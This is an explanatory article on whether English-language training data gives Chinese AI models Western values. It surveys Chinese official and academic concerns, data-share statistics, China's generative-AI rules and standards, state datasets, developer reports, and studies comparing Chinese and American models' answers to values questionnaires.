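# Does English-language training data give Chinese AI models Western values?

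## What is the worry about foreign training data, and who holds it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Chinese models include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese scholars, researchers at state institutes and (more guardedly) officials have warned that such models pick up Western values because most of the text they learn from is in English. The Chinese term is "value bias" (价值观偏差), which means a model's departure from the values it ought to express. China officially defines those as the twelve "core socialist values", and its rules have required public AI services to uphold them since 2023.

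The warning tends to conflate the language of a text, the country it comes from, and the values or political positions that a model ends up expressing, though these don't always match. China Daily, for example, is a Chinese state newspaper published in English. A Taipei newspaper is in Chinese, but mainland rules class it, along with anything from Hong Kong or Macao, as "outside the border" (境外), the same category as a New York newspaper. A model can also be trained on a great deal of text from China Daily or a Taipei newspaper and still give answers that don't match the views of either.

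### How a model takes in text

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the program is given a stretch of text and predicts the next piece (a word or part of one), then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to make the right prediction slightly more likely next time. It repeats this across a body of text called a corpus. Colville, in *_China_Chatbot_15*, a 2025 newsletter on Chinese AI, describes a typical corpus as hundreds of billions of items from the internet, minus whatever the developers remove. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions.

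In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers by showing it chosen examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that raters prefer. The result is the chat model that people use. Post-training can change what a model says about a contested subject and whether it discusses the subject at all. A model can therefore acquire values in at least two stages, pretraining and post-training, and the worry about foreign text mainly concerns pretraining.

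### How much Chinese text there is

Chinese writing on this subject repeatedly cites two percentages. Wang and Zhi (2024), who work at a research institute under China's industry ministry, give both in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* ("Promote high-quality AI datasets and the use of data resources"). They report that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the text on the world's websites and 4.8% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from.

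The two numbers count different things. The 1.3% matches the share of *websites* in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which put Chinese at 1.3% and English at 49.6% in April 2026. W3Techs counts each site once, however many pages it has. Common Crawl counts *pages*. Its published statistics go by each document's primary language, as identified by a language detector, according to a Common Crawl notice reproduced on the site of Greenstone, a software project. A large Chinese forum therefore counts as one site for W3Techs but can add a great many pages to Common Crawl. Neither figure counts words, though word counts would be closer to what a model learns from.

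Both sources also overrepresent English. Common Crawl has said that its data has always been biased towards English. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI) argues that methods like W3Techs' overstate English because they handle multilingual sites badly. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), a count designed to correct for this, found that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites were in English. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) also shows the English share falling from 63.6% in January 2022 to 49.4% in January 2026. The Chinese share fell too, from 2.8% in 2015 to 1.1% at the start of 2026.

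Those percentages measure what a crawler can reach, so their decline does not mean Chinese people write less. Wang and Zhi explain that some 900 million Chinese internet users moved to mobile apps, whose owners cut the links to the open web to protect their "data moats". Many apps have no browser version, require an account, and block outside search engines.

They are also weak evidence of what a given developer uses, since developers don't have to train on languages in the proportions found on the web. In *大模型如何更懂“中国话”* ("How can large models better understand Chinese?"), an article on the state-run news site Huanqiu, Wang Yunshan reports that Chinese now makes up over 60% of the training data in most domestic models and as much as 80% in some. If that is right, the 1.3% figure is a poor guide to those models' training data.

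### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the worry goes like this:

1. Most of the text available for training is in English.
2. English text carries Western values.
3. A model absorbs the values in the text it reads.
4. Chinese developers train on that text, so their models will express Western values.

Wang and Zhi summarize the worry in half a sentence, writing that Chinese models trained mainly on open English corpora will lean Western in their thinking (偏西方化). Nearly every step in this argument is a checkable factual claim.

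Step 1 holds for the open web, with the caveats above, but may fail for a particular model's corpus. Step 2 depends partly on definition, because someone has to decide what counts as a Western value before counting any. It is also too broad, since a chemistry paper in English contains little that a Beijing official would object to. Wang and Zhi partly concede this. They write that machine translation can make up for missing Chinese text where the content is objective knowledge, but that translated opinion carries the values of the source language. By their account, translating an American editorial into Chinese doesn't make it safer, because the risk depends on where a text comes from, not on its language.

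There is decent evidence for something like step 3. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis by Pierson and Wang from August 2026, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked American chatbots questions such as whether China is an autocracy. Answers in Chinese were far more favourable to Beijing than answers in English, most likely because the models rely on Chinese state media for their Chinese-language information. So models do seem to pick up political positions from their training data. But the effect followed the language of the question, which makes it less obvious that a large amount of English training text will influence what a model tells a user in Chinese.

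Step 4 also depends on post-training leaving the absorbed values in place, an assumption seldom made explicit in the warnings. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking Chinese models survey questions.

### What Chinese officials, scholars and state media have said

The first reactions to ChatGPT in China were not especially fearful. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, a newsletter digest from early 2023, found that officials and experts saw plenty of opportunity and would prefer a successful Chinese alternative. Most of the alarm appears in academic journals, where "ideological security" (意识形态安全), the protection of the Party's ideas against rival ones, is an established subject.

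In *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, Li, Huang and Gu (2024) of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, name "data feeding" (数据投喂) as one of four ways values can infiltrate through ChatGPT. Their stated aim is to prevent the spread of uncontrollable information and strengthen the mainstream value system. The paper describes how values could spread through data feeding but doesn't measure how much they do.

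*Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China* offers some evidence. The researchers gave ChatGPT keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and analysed the replies using critical discourse analysis, a method of examining texts for the power relations behind them. They found negative narratives about authoritarianism, human rights and the threat of conflict, and concluded that ChatGPT had become an ideological agent of the United States and the West. They blame Western-dominated datasets, Western political and commercial interests, and the way such systems generate text. But they also treat ChatGPT's habit of setting out both sides and then summing up as a way of hiding its ideological stance, which makes it hard to see what answer, short of endorsement, they would accept as unbiased.

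Other scholars raise similar concerns, but not about pretraining data. Yan and Qin (2023), in *生成式人工智能赋能思想政治教育的价值、问题与对策*, a paper on generative AI in political education from a school of Marxism in Xi'an, fear that teachers who rely too much on AI will weaken the spread of mainstream values, because political education is work with people. This concern would apply even if the model's training data contained nothing objectionable. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CVC*, a Chinese Academy of Sciences paper presenting a large collection of Chinese value rules, object to Western cultural bias in how researchers evaluate and align models, which happens after pretraining.

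Officials have been less specific. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a warning about contaminated training data on its WeChat account on 5 August 2025. Zou (2025), in the China Daily report *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, writes that the ministry listed false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints, and described them as a risk to national security. That list would cover foreign commentary on Xinjiang as well as domestic rumour and spam.

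State media have recently covered the subject more, usually emphasizing the supply of data. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, reported for the South China Morning Post that the Party newspaper Guangming Daily filled a whole page on 5 July 2026 with three articles calling for faster and better coordinated work on Chinese-language data. In the Huanqiu article, Meng Qingguo, a professor at Tsinghua University, compares data to a textbook whose language affects the knowledge a model acquires. But the dangers Wang Yunshan quotes from Meng are rather practical: a model short of Chinese data is exposed to licensing restrictions and late updates.

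People outside China share this worry. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on China's AI strategy by Colville, Yang and colleagues, notes that Singapore's digital minister has said Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) is largely critical of Chinese tests for AI models, but it accepts their premise that AI training tilts towards Western languages and values, and calls this "a real problem". It cites a 2024 American study in which ChatGPT's cultural leanings resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

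### The Beijing Institute of Technology test

The best-known Chinese test of ChatGPT came out in March 2023, and people cite it for claims it doesn't support. *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023) tested the chatbot on nine Chinese datasets for four tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, summarising, reading comprehension, and answering factual questions without a reference text.

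ChatGPT did well on most of the tasks. It beat WeLM, a Chinese model, at summarising, and on a test of common-sense reading it scored 85.1%, against 87.6% for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. It did worse on factual recall, answering 16.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory, against 24.1% for ERNIE. When asked to name the first Chinese woman to play in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, it named Yao Ming, a man, instead of Zheng Haixia. When asked about Zhang Huaping, a computer scientist and the paper's lead author, it invented a career in nanomaterials at a different university.

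These mistakes, such as saying that Yao Ming played in the WNBA, are consistent with training on too little Chinese text. They do not reflect Western values.

The political complaints are different. According to Pierson and Wang, the researchers also wrote that ChatGPT produced a large amount of "biased commentary about China" and that it "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions about China". These two complaints also differ from each other. Biased commentary could come from the corpus, and more Chinese text might change it. But a model trained only on Chinese text could still answer political questions, because willingness to answer is not a slant and developers commonly teach refusal in post-training.

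A larger limit is that the test examined an American chatbot, in a version OpenAI has since updated many times, and its results may date quickly, according to the paper. The discourse study and the defence university article also use ChatGPT as their case. Their conclusions may well be right about ChatGPT, but applying them to Chinese models assumes that a developer in Hangzhou who uses much the same web text will end up with a model that has much the same values, which is what is in dispute.

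### How analysts abroad read the worry

Analysts outside China have mostly asked what Beijing's aims are, and their answers differ but are compatible. Alex Colville, who wrote for the China Media Project and is now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, emphasises control of content. Colville sees training data as one means by which the Party-state can bias models in its favour, often under the name of "debiasing", since under Chinese law the Party decides what counts as objective. Much Chinese writing supports this view. The defence university authors say outright that they want to consolidate mainstream values. The chapter *训练数据的采集与清洗* ("Collecting and cleaning training data"), from a Tsinghua University Press textbook, lists "correct value orientation" as something to check in a dataset, in the same line as copyright and privacy, as if it were routine engineering. A complaint that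 a chatbot fails to dodge political questions is also hard to read as anything but a wish for control.

Control does not explain most of what Wang and Zhi wrote, however. They name eight causes of the shortage of Chinese training data, and none is about values. China never built a long-term archive of its web pages like the one Common Crawl built for the English-language web. Fewer than 30% of some 200,000 ancient Chinese titles have been digitized. The number of government data portals grew from 3 in 2012 to 243 in July 2024, but much of their data is thin or out of date, and some portals stop supplying data without explanation. Copyright holders want payment, and ministries and companies do not share their data.

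All of this supports the view of Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, that the main problem is a lack of usable data. Lu told Pierson and Wang that removing domestic obstacles to the flow of data is China's top priority, and that the shortage is one reason Chinese labs rely so heavily on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated research academy, wrote in July 2026 that competition in AI is also about the supply of high-quality data. The same month, China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) presented a new national collection of scientific data as a way to give researchers reliable information. Of the three readings, Lu's has the most detailed support in Chinese sources. It also puts some of the blame on Chinese platforms and ministries for locking away Chinese text, even if English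 dominates the web.

China has released large datasets for anyone to download, some of them in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Pierson and Wang that the overarching goal is "to make the world safer for the party". Beijing describes the releases as help for developing countries, but Chinese writers can be franker. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed the Politburo on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that whoever takes the initiative in AI will command greater "discourse power", the Party's term for influence over how the world talks about things. Colville and colleagues quote a journalism professor at Fudan University who, in a December 2024 article in a journal under the Party's Propaganda Department, urged China to consider how generative AI could offer an alternative to "Western-centrism". The professor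 had foreign audiences in mind. That ambition does not depend on Chinese models having absorbed Western values.

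## What do Chinese rules, state datasets and developers do about foreign data?

Chinese rules deal with values mainly in a model's answers to users. They cover training text much less, and where they do, they deal with its source rather than its language.

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold core socialist values. It also forbids content such as incitement to subvert the state and material that harms the national image. The Chinese wording is "must not generate" (不得生成), so the ban applies to a model's answers. A provider that finds illegal content in those answers must stop the output and correct the model, for instance through further training.

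Article 7 covers training data and does not mention values. Providers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information, and work to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. Article 4 requires them to guard against discrimination when they select training data. Neither article mentions the language of a text or its country of origin. "Objectivity" could carry political weight if the Party decides what is objective, as Colville argues. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public there.

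### How the clause on foreign-source data changed

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, turns these general duties into requirements an assessor can check. It published a draft of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in October 2023 and the finished version in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but companies can't easily ignore it because it supports the filing process that services able to sway public opinion must go through.

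| Subject | October 2023 draft | February 2024 version | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sources | Providers must reasonably match domestic and foreign sources | The same, but only "if it is necessary" to use foreign data | As in 2024 |
| Languages | Several sources for each language, "such as Chinese, English" | As in 2023 | As in 2023 |
| Sources with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Provider must blacklist them | Provider must not collect them or train on them | As in 2024 |
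| Information the state blocks under cybersecurity rules | Provider must not train on it | As in 2023, with policy documents added to the grounds for blocking | No such clause in the chapter on training data |

Read literally, the 2023 draft would have required providers to train on some text from outside the mainland. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated all three documents, interpreted the draft as requiring more foreign-language content. That goes a little beyond the wording and confuses language with origin. A provider could have met the rule on foreign sources with Chinese-language newspapers from Taipei, and the rule on several English sources with English-language state media from the mainland.

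Since February 2024, providers have been allowed to train on mainland data alone, and they have had to balance any foreign-source data with domestic data. The rules refer to using foreign data "if it is necessary", but this wording has little effect in practice because providers don't have to show that they needed the data. Under the assessment method attached to the 2025 standard, the assessor checks only whether a provider used foreign-source data and, if so, whether each batch of training data had a "reasonable proportion" of domestic and foreign material.

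The removal of the clause on blocked information may matter more. The 2023 draft tied that clause to Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the authorities block prohibited information from abroad. The clause therefore came close to excluding whole foreign sites because the state had blocked them. The explicit test in the 2025 standard is what the pages contain.

### How the 2025 standard works

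Before collecting data from a source, a provider checks a random sample for illegal or unhealthy information. If more than 5% of the content fails, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the remaining data, using keywords, automatic classifiers or people, to remove any forbidden content.

A "source" can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset. If 20,000 pages in an open dataset of a million web pages contain forbidden content, the share is 2%, and a provider may use the dataset after filtering those pages out. If 100 of the 1,000 articles on a small news site contain such content, the share is 10%, and the provider can't use any of the site, including the articles that pass. The rule is therefore more likely to exclude outlets that write a lot about Chinese politics than large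 general collections of English text, where such writing is a small share.

Assessors then manually check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) from the filtered data, and 96% must be clean. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

Assessors test the model's answers separately. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every language the service supports. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model that refuses to discuss China at all would fail.

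It is hard to know how strictly anyone applies the standard. CSET doubts that its stricter parts are enforceable, given the competition among Chinese developers and how fast they release models. The organisations that drafted it include the developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

### Which of the listed risks concern values

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains eight risks that the standard classes as violations of core socialist values. The second contains nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, nationality or sex. The other 14 risks concern business offences (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The first 29 risks count towards the 5% rule, so a source can fail for piracy or privacy reasons even if it has no political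 content.

The first group lists subversion, threats to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. Despite the group's heading, it does not list the twelve core socialist values, which include harmony, equality and patriotism. The eight categories mostly concern political positions and public order. An American newspaper's editorial on Xinjiang could easily count as harming the national image. An American advice column that tells readers to put their own happiness before their parents' wishes is a much better example of a Western value, but it would be hard to fit under any of the eight, so a provider could train on many such columns and still follow the standard.

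### Is there a cap on English?

None of the three texts caps English, and their call for several sources in each language implies that developers will use it. A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and has no cap either. Clause 5.3(b) requires a provider that uses foreign-source data to include a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same batch, but sets no figure. It also omits the wording about necessity and applies "if" a provider uses such data. The clause was a late addition, since the requirements in the same two agencies' 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology*, include nothing like it. Even a strict numerical requirement would limit text by origin rather than by language.

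The companion standard addresses values more directly in two other places. Providers must assess each language separately, with its own keyword lists and classifiers, and must check that translation has not changed whether a text is safe. This partly addresses Wang and Zhi's point that translated opinions keep their original values. For post-training, GB/T 45652-2025 recommends a "value alignment" check on prompts, annotated examples and data for distillation. The check is optional in an assessment and refers to "human values" (人类价值观), not core socialist values. Data used for alignment itself must also conform to "human values".

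In December 2025, the internet regulator made a more direct demand in draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots. It told providers to train on datasets that conform to core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture. The measures took effect in July 2026. They cover only one kind of product, but the draft clause shows that regulators can write rules requiring training data to reflect particular values.

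### What the state's datasets contain

The Chinese state builds some datasets to replace Western values with Chinese ones, but most of its recent effort goes into supplying data for industry and science. This suggests that replacing values is not regulators' main aim.

Of these datasets, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 is the most obviously meant for general language models. The Cybersecurity Association of China and the national internet emergency centre released it on 15 September 2026, under the guidance of the internet regulator. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), a report on a technology news site, lists Baidu, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu among the contributors. Users register and verify their identity to get the data. The stated purpose is to provide "trusted" data (可信数据) for training. The People's Daily announcement, which 网易 reposted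 as *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), does not mention values. Text prepared under the regulator's guidance probably contains little the regulator would object to, but it is better described as safe than as chosen to teach values.

The new corpus is also small, at 120 GB. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the corpus holds at most about 40 billion characters. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one token per character, the corpus would be only about 0.1% of that. It can add good Chinese text to a developer's training data, but it is too small to replace the English text.

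The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory made a more explicit claim about values. It said it had worked to align the first release of its WanJuan dataset, more than two terabytes of text, images and video published in 2023, with mainstream Chinese values. Yet in 2024 it also published WanJuan-CC, a cleaned collection of English web pages from Common Crawl, and made 100 billion tokens of it freely available, more than twice the likely size of Corpus 4.0.

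The dataset most directly about values is the CVC, Wu and colleagues' collection of more than 250,000 value rules, arranged under 12 core values and 50 derived ones. The researchers used the rules to generate about 400,000 moral dilemmas for testing models. The CVC is a tool for evaluation and alignment, not a substitute for a pretraining corpus.

The largest plan concerns industry datasets rather than foreign data. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, issued it in June 2026, and it runs to the end of 2028. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) summarises its six actions, which cover supply, annotation, quality, industrial use, management and commercial value. The April draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality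 Industrial Datasets* (2026), lists 23 fields, from farming and meteorology to self-driving cars. Only one of its 20 numbered items deals with ethics. It calls for a "value orientation based on benefit to society" and for care against bias and discrimination, but doesn't mention foreign or English text. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, classifies the programme as state aid.

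Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, connects the state's dataset planning with social control and national security. That may be right about who will be able to see and manage the data, but which values a model learns is a separate matter. China Daily reported in July 2026 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 institutions had jointly built the Aocang scientific corpus, which also fits the industrial reading. *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), a study of local governments' practice, puts the public effort at an "initial exploration stage".

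### Why developers use English, and what they disclose

Developers want English text because so much technical writing is in English. DeepSeek explained this unusually clearly in its 2024 report on DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model. The training data was 87% code, 10% English text about code and 3% general Chinese text. The English text came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the question site StackExchange. DeepSeek included it to help the model understand programming concepts, use software libraries and fix bugs, and very little of it could be objectionable on ideological grounds. The Chinese text was included to improve the model's Chinese.

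Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K2, a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to its 2025 report, the company translated good mathematical material from other languages into English to expand its supply of mathematics data. This suggests that it did not regard English as a contaminant.

But more English doesn't always help. In 2024, while developing DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek compared small models trained on different mathematical corpora. Training on the mostly English corpora did little to improve mathematical performance in Chinese and sometimes made it worse, while training on DeepSeek's own corpus, which had plenty of English and Chinese, improved performance in both languages. The corpora also differed in size and quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it does give developers a non-ideological reason to want good Chinese text.

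Developers' reports on general models give totals but not each language's share of the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) describes training on 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation, but gives no percentage for any of them. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, describes a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly English and Chinese, with more mathematics, code and other languages added. Most of the training documents for GLM-4.5 are English and Chinese web pages, according to Zhipu AI's 2025 report, which doesn't give the split between the two languages.

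This makes the official figure on Chinese text hard to check. The 60% to 80% that Wang Yunshan reported for domestic models comes from Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, who gave it at a government press conference in August 2025. Liu did not name the models, and it is unclear whether the percentages count tokens, documents or bytes, or whether they cover pretraining, post-training or both. For example, if a hospital chatbot was adapted with Chinese medical records, Chinese text could make up 80% of its post-training data but a much smaller share of its base model's training data.

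One published ratio suggests a lower Chinese share than Liu's figure. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the training data for DeepSeek-V2 had about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. Chinese therefore made up about 53% of the tokens in the two languages, and less of the whole corpus if other material is counted. DeepSeek-V2 is only one model, and an older one, so Liu could still be right about most models in 2025. But Liu's agency is responsible for increasing the supply of Chinese data and has an interest in showing that it has grown, so Liu's figure is better treated as an official's estimate than as a measurement.

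### Filtering values out of the corpus

The DeepSeek-V2 report also describes roughly the kind of filtering that people worried about foreign text would recommend. DeepSeek removed contentious material from the pretraining corpus, including values shaped by particular regional cultures, so that the model would not take sides on disputed subjects. The model then did worse than its competitors on the moral questions in MMLU, a widely used American test of knowledge. DeepSeek attributed this to the filtering because it believes those questions reflect American values.

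DeepSeek had three people independently answer 420 of the moral questions, and they agreed poorly with one another and with the official answers. DeepSeek took this as support for its explanation, but the disagreement could equally mean that the questions are bad, in which case a low score is weak evidence of anyone's values. The company did not report training a second model on the unfiltered text, which would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

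Filtering on this scale is expensive and removes text that a developer might otherwise want. In 2025 Lin Tao proposed being lenient about the data that goes into a model and strict about what comes out. The current standard is lenient in letting providers decide what share of their data comes from foreign sources, but it requires 96% to 98% of sampled training data to be clean, compared with 90% of sampled answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because assessors choose questions that are likely to draw out bad answers, while most training text is harmless. A regulator who followed Lin's advice would relax the requirement for training data and tighten the one for answers. Developers could then keep more of their English text but would have to do more work in post-training.

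## Do Chinese models answer more like Chinese or American people?

On questions of personal morality, such as whether divorce can be justified, most tests find that Chinese models answer more like American people than like Chinese people. On political questions about China, Chinese models are generally more favourable to Beijing than American models are, particularly when the question is in Chinese. The same model can show both patterns, so its answers on morality are a poor guide to its politics.

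### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of moral values in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two versions of Qwen, and to ten American models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5 according to how well each describes them. The statements cover six areas: care for others, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The other questionnaire consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values that has run since 1981. For each question, people rate how justifiable an action is, such as euthanasia or divorce, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

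The researchers told each model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality, and tested each of these three personas in English and in Chinese. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared these with the answers of 517 Chinese and 515 American people to the moral foundations statements, and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people to the World Values Survey questions.

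### How the similarity score works

Some people give high ratings to everything, so comparing raw numbers would be misleading. Haslett and colleagues compared which items each rater scored above or below that rater's own average. Here is an example with invented ratings on three items:

| Rater | Ratings | Mean | Ratings minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 2, 0, -2 |
| American respondent | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 1, 0, -1 |
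| Chinese respondent | 3, 5, 4 | 4 | -1, 1, 0 |

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two rows in the last column. It is calculated by multiplying the rows item by item, adding up the products, and dividing by both rows' lengths (the square root of each row's sum of squares). For the model and the American, the products add up to 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the lengths multiply to √8 × √2 = 4, so the cosine is 1, the highest possible. For the model and the Chinese respondent, the products add up to -2, so the cosine is -2/4 = -0.5. The researchers also divided each rater's numbers by their spread, which doesn't affect the cosine.

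The model and the American get a perfect score even though the model gave the third item a 1 and the American gave it a 3. The score reflects priorities and is not affected by how strict or lenient a rater is overall.

### What the comparison found

All twenty models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral foundations statements, the gap was about 0.175, and a model's origin made no detectable difference.

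The models' use of English doesn't explain this result, because the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans with the answers in English. Measured separately on the World Values Survey items, matching the language to the respondents raised similarity by 0.042 and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. Both effects are larger than the effect of a model's origin, but most of the gap remains.

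Two facts complicate these results. Five models, including DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE-4.5, refused some of the World Values Survey questions every time, so the 0.30 figure comes from eight Chinese models and seven American ones. On the moral foundations statements, the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so Chinese respondents evidently disagree with one another a good deal. Every model still leaned towards Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

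### The questions behind the gap

Haslett and colleagues tested which questions mattered by removing them in turn and recalculating the scores. On the moral foundations statements, only removing the care statements narrowed the gap, by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and models rated the care statements very high, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Removing the loyalty and authority statements made the models look even less like Chinese respondents.

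On the World Values Survey, the question about homosexuality contributed most (0.028), followed by those about corporal punishment (0.025), casual sex (0.019) and illicitly claiming government benefits (0.018). Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and illicit benefit claims more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' on all four questions, and Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

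Only some of this resembles what Chinese critics mean by Western values. Tolerance of casual sex might qualify, but officials would probably not object to a model's strong concern for other people's suffering or its disapproval of benefit fraud. Little of this would clearly breach the legal duty to uphold core socialist values.

### Other questionnaires, other answers

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar result using a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and "power distance" (the acceptance of unequal power). They added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's, and counted a total of 90 or less as a strong match. Asked in English with no persona, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25. Both models were closer to the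 United States than to China in all six combinations of language and persona.

Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an American model, matched China strongly, and it did so when asked in Chinese (89.25). But Luther and Brown changed the questions from "do you feel" to "does the average person feel" so that the models would answer. Their results may reflect how the models describe ordinary people more than any values of the models' own.

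A small model did no better when asked to imitate Chinese people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested three models by having them answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education. Across the three models and three countries, the worst match was between Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents. Qwen3-4B was the only Chinese model tested, so the result is minor support at best.

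The clearest disagreement comes from *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site, and converted the answers into scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, American models tended to agree that "unpaid internships should be banned", while Chinese models tended to disagree, which the researchers took as a sign of greater power distance in the Chinese models. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two countries.

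That comparison used only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, so it exaggerates how far apart they are. When the researchers included every relevant statement, Qwen2.5-72B still fitted the Chinese pattern but DeepSeek-R1 didn't. On power distance, where scores could run from -2 to 2, DeepSeek scored -0.43 and Qwen -0.04 when asked in Chinese. Of the American models, which were asked in English, GPT-4.1 scored -0.10 and Llama 3 scored -0.52. Qwen was much closer to GPT-4.1 than to DeepSeek.

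Qwen2.5-72B was also among the twenty models Haslett and colleagues tested, so it looks American on one test and Chinese on the other. Their design is stronger for this question because Chinese and American people answered the same questions as the models. Negru and colleagues had only national scores from a different survey, and the four models they tested had also labelled the direction of each statement, with people checking a sample. Still, Negru and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat 19 questions about justifiable behaviour as a measure of a model's general values.

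In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). They asked each model every question 300 times per language. The answers clustered more by language than by model, so Qwen's answers in Chinese were closer to GPT's answers in Chinese than to Qwen's own answers in English.

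This is compatible with the small effect of language in Haslett and colleagues' study, because Han and Liu measured how much the answers changed, and answers can change without becoming more like those of Chinese people. Most questions produced similar answers in every language, but the answers to a minority of questions shifted a lot. Han and Liu also found that human respondents were clearly separate from all four models in every language. So a model can answer more like Americans than Chinese people without answering like a typical American.

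### Models released in 2026

The models Haslett and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, The Economist gave World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, according to extracts in the blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026). Most models were more secular than the populations of Western democracies and put more weight on "self-expression" (personal freedom, as opposed to economic and physical security). On The Economist's map of the results, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash was next to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at the far end for self-expression.

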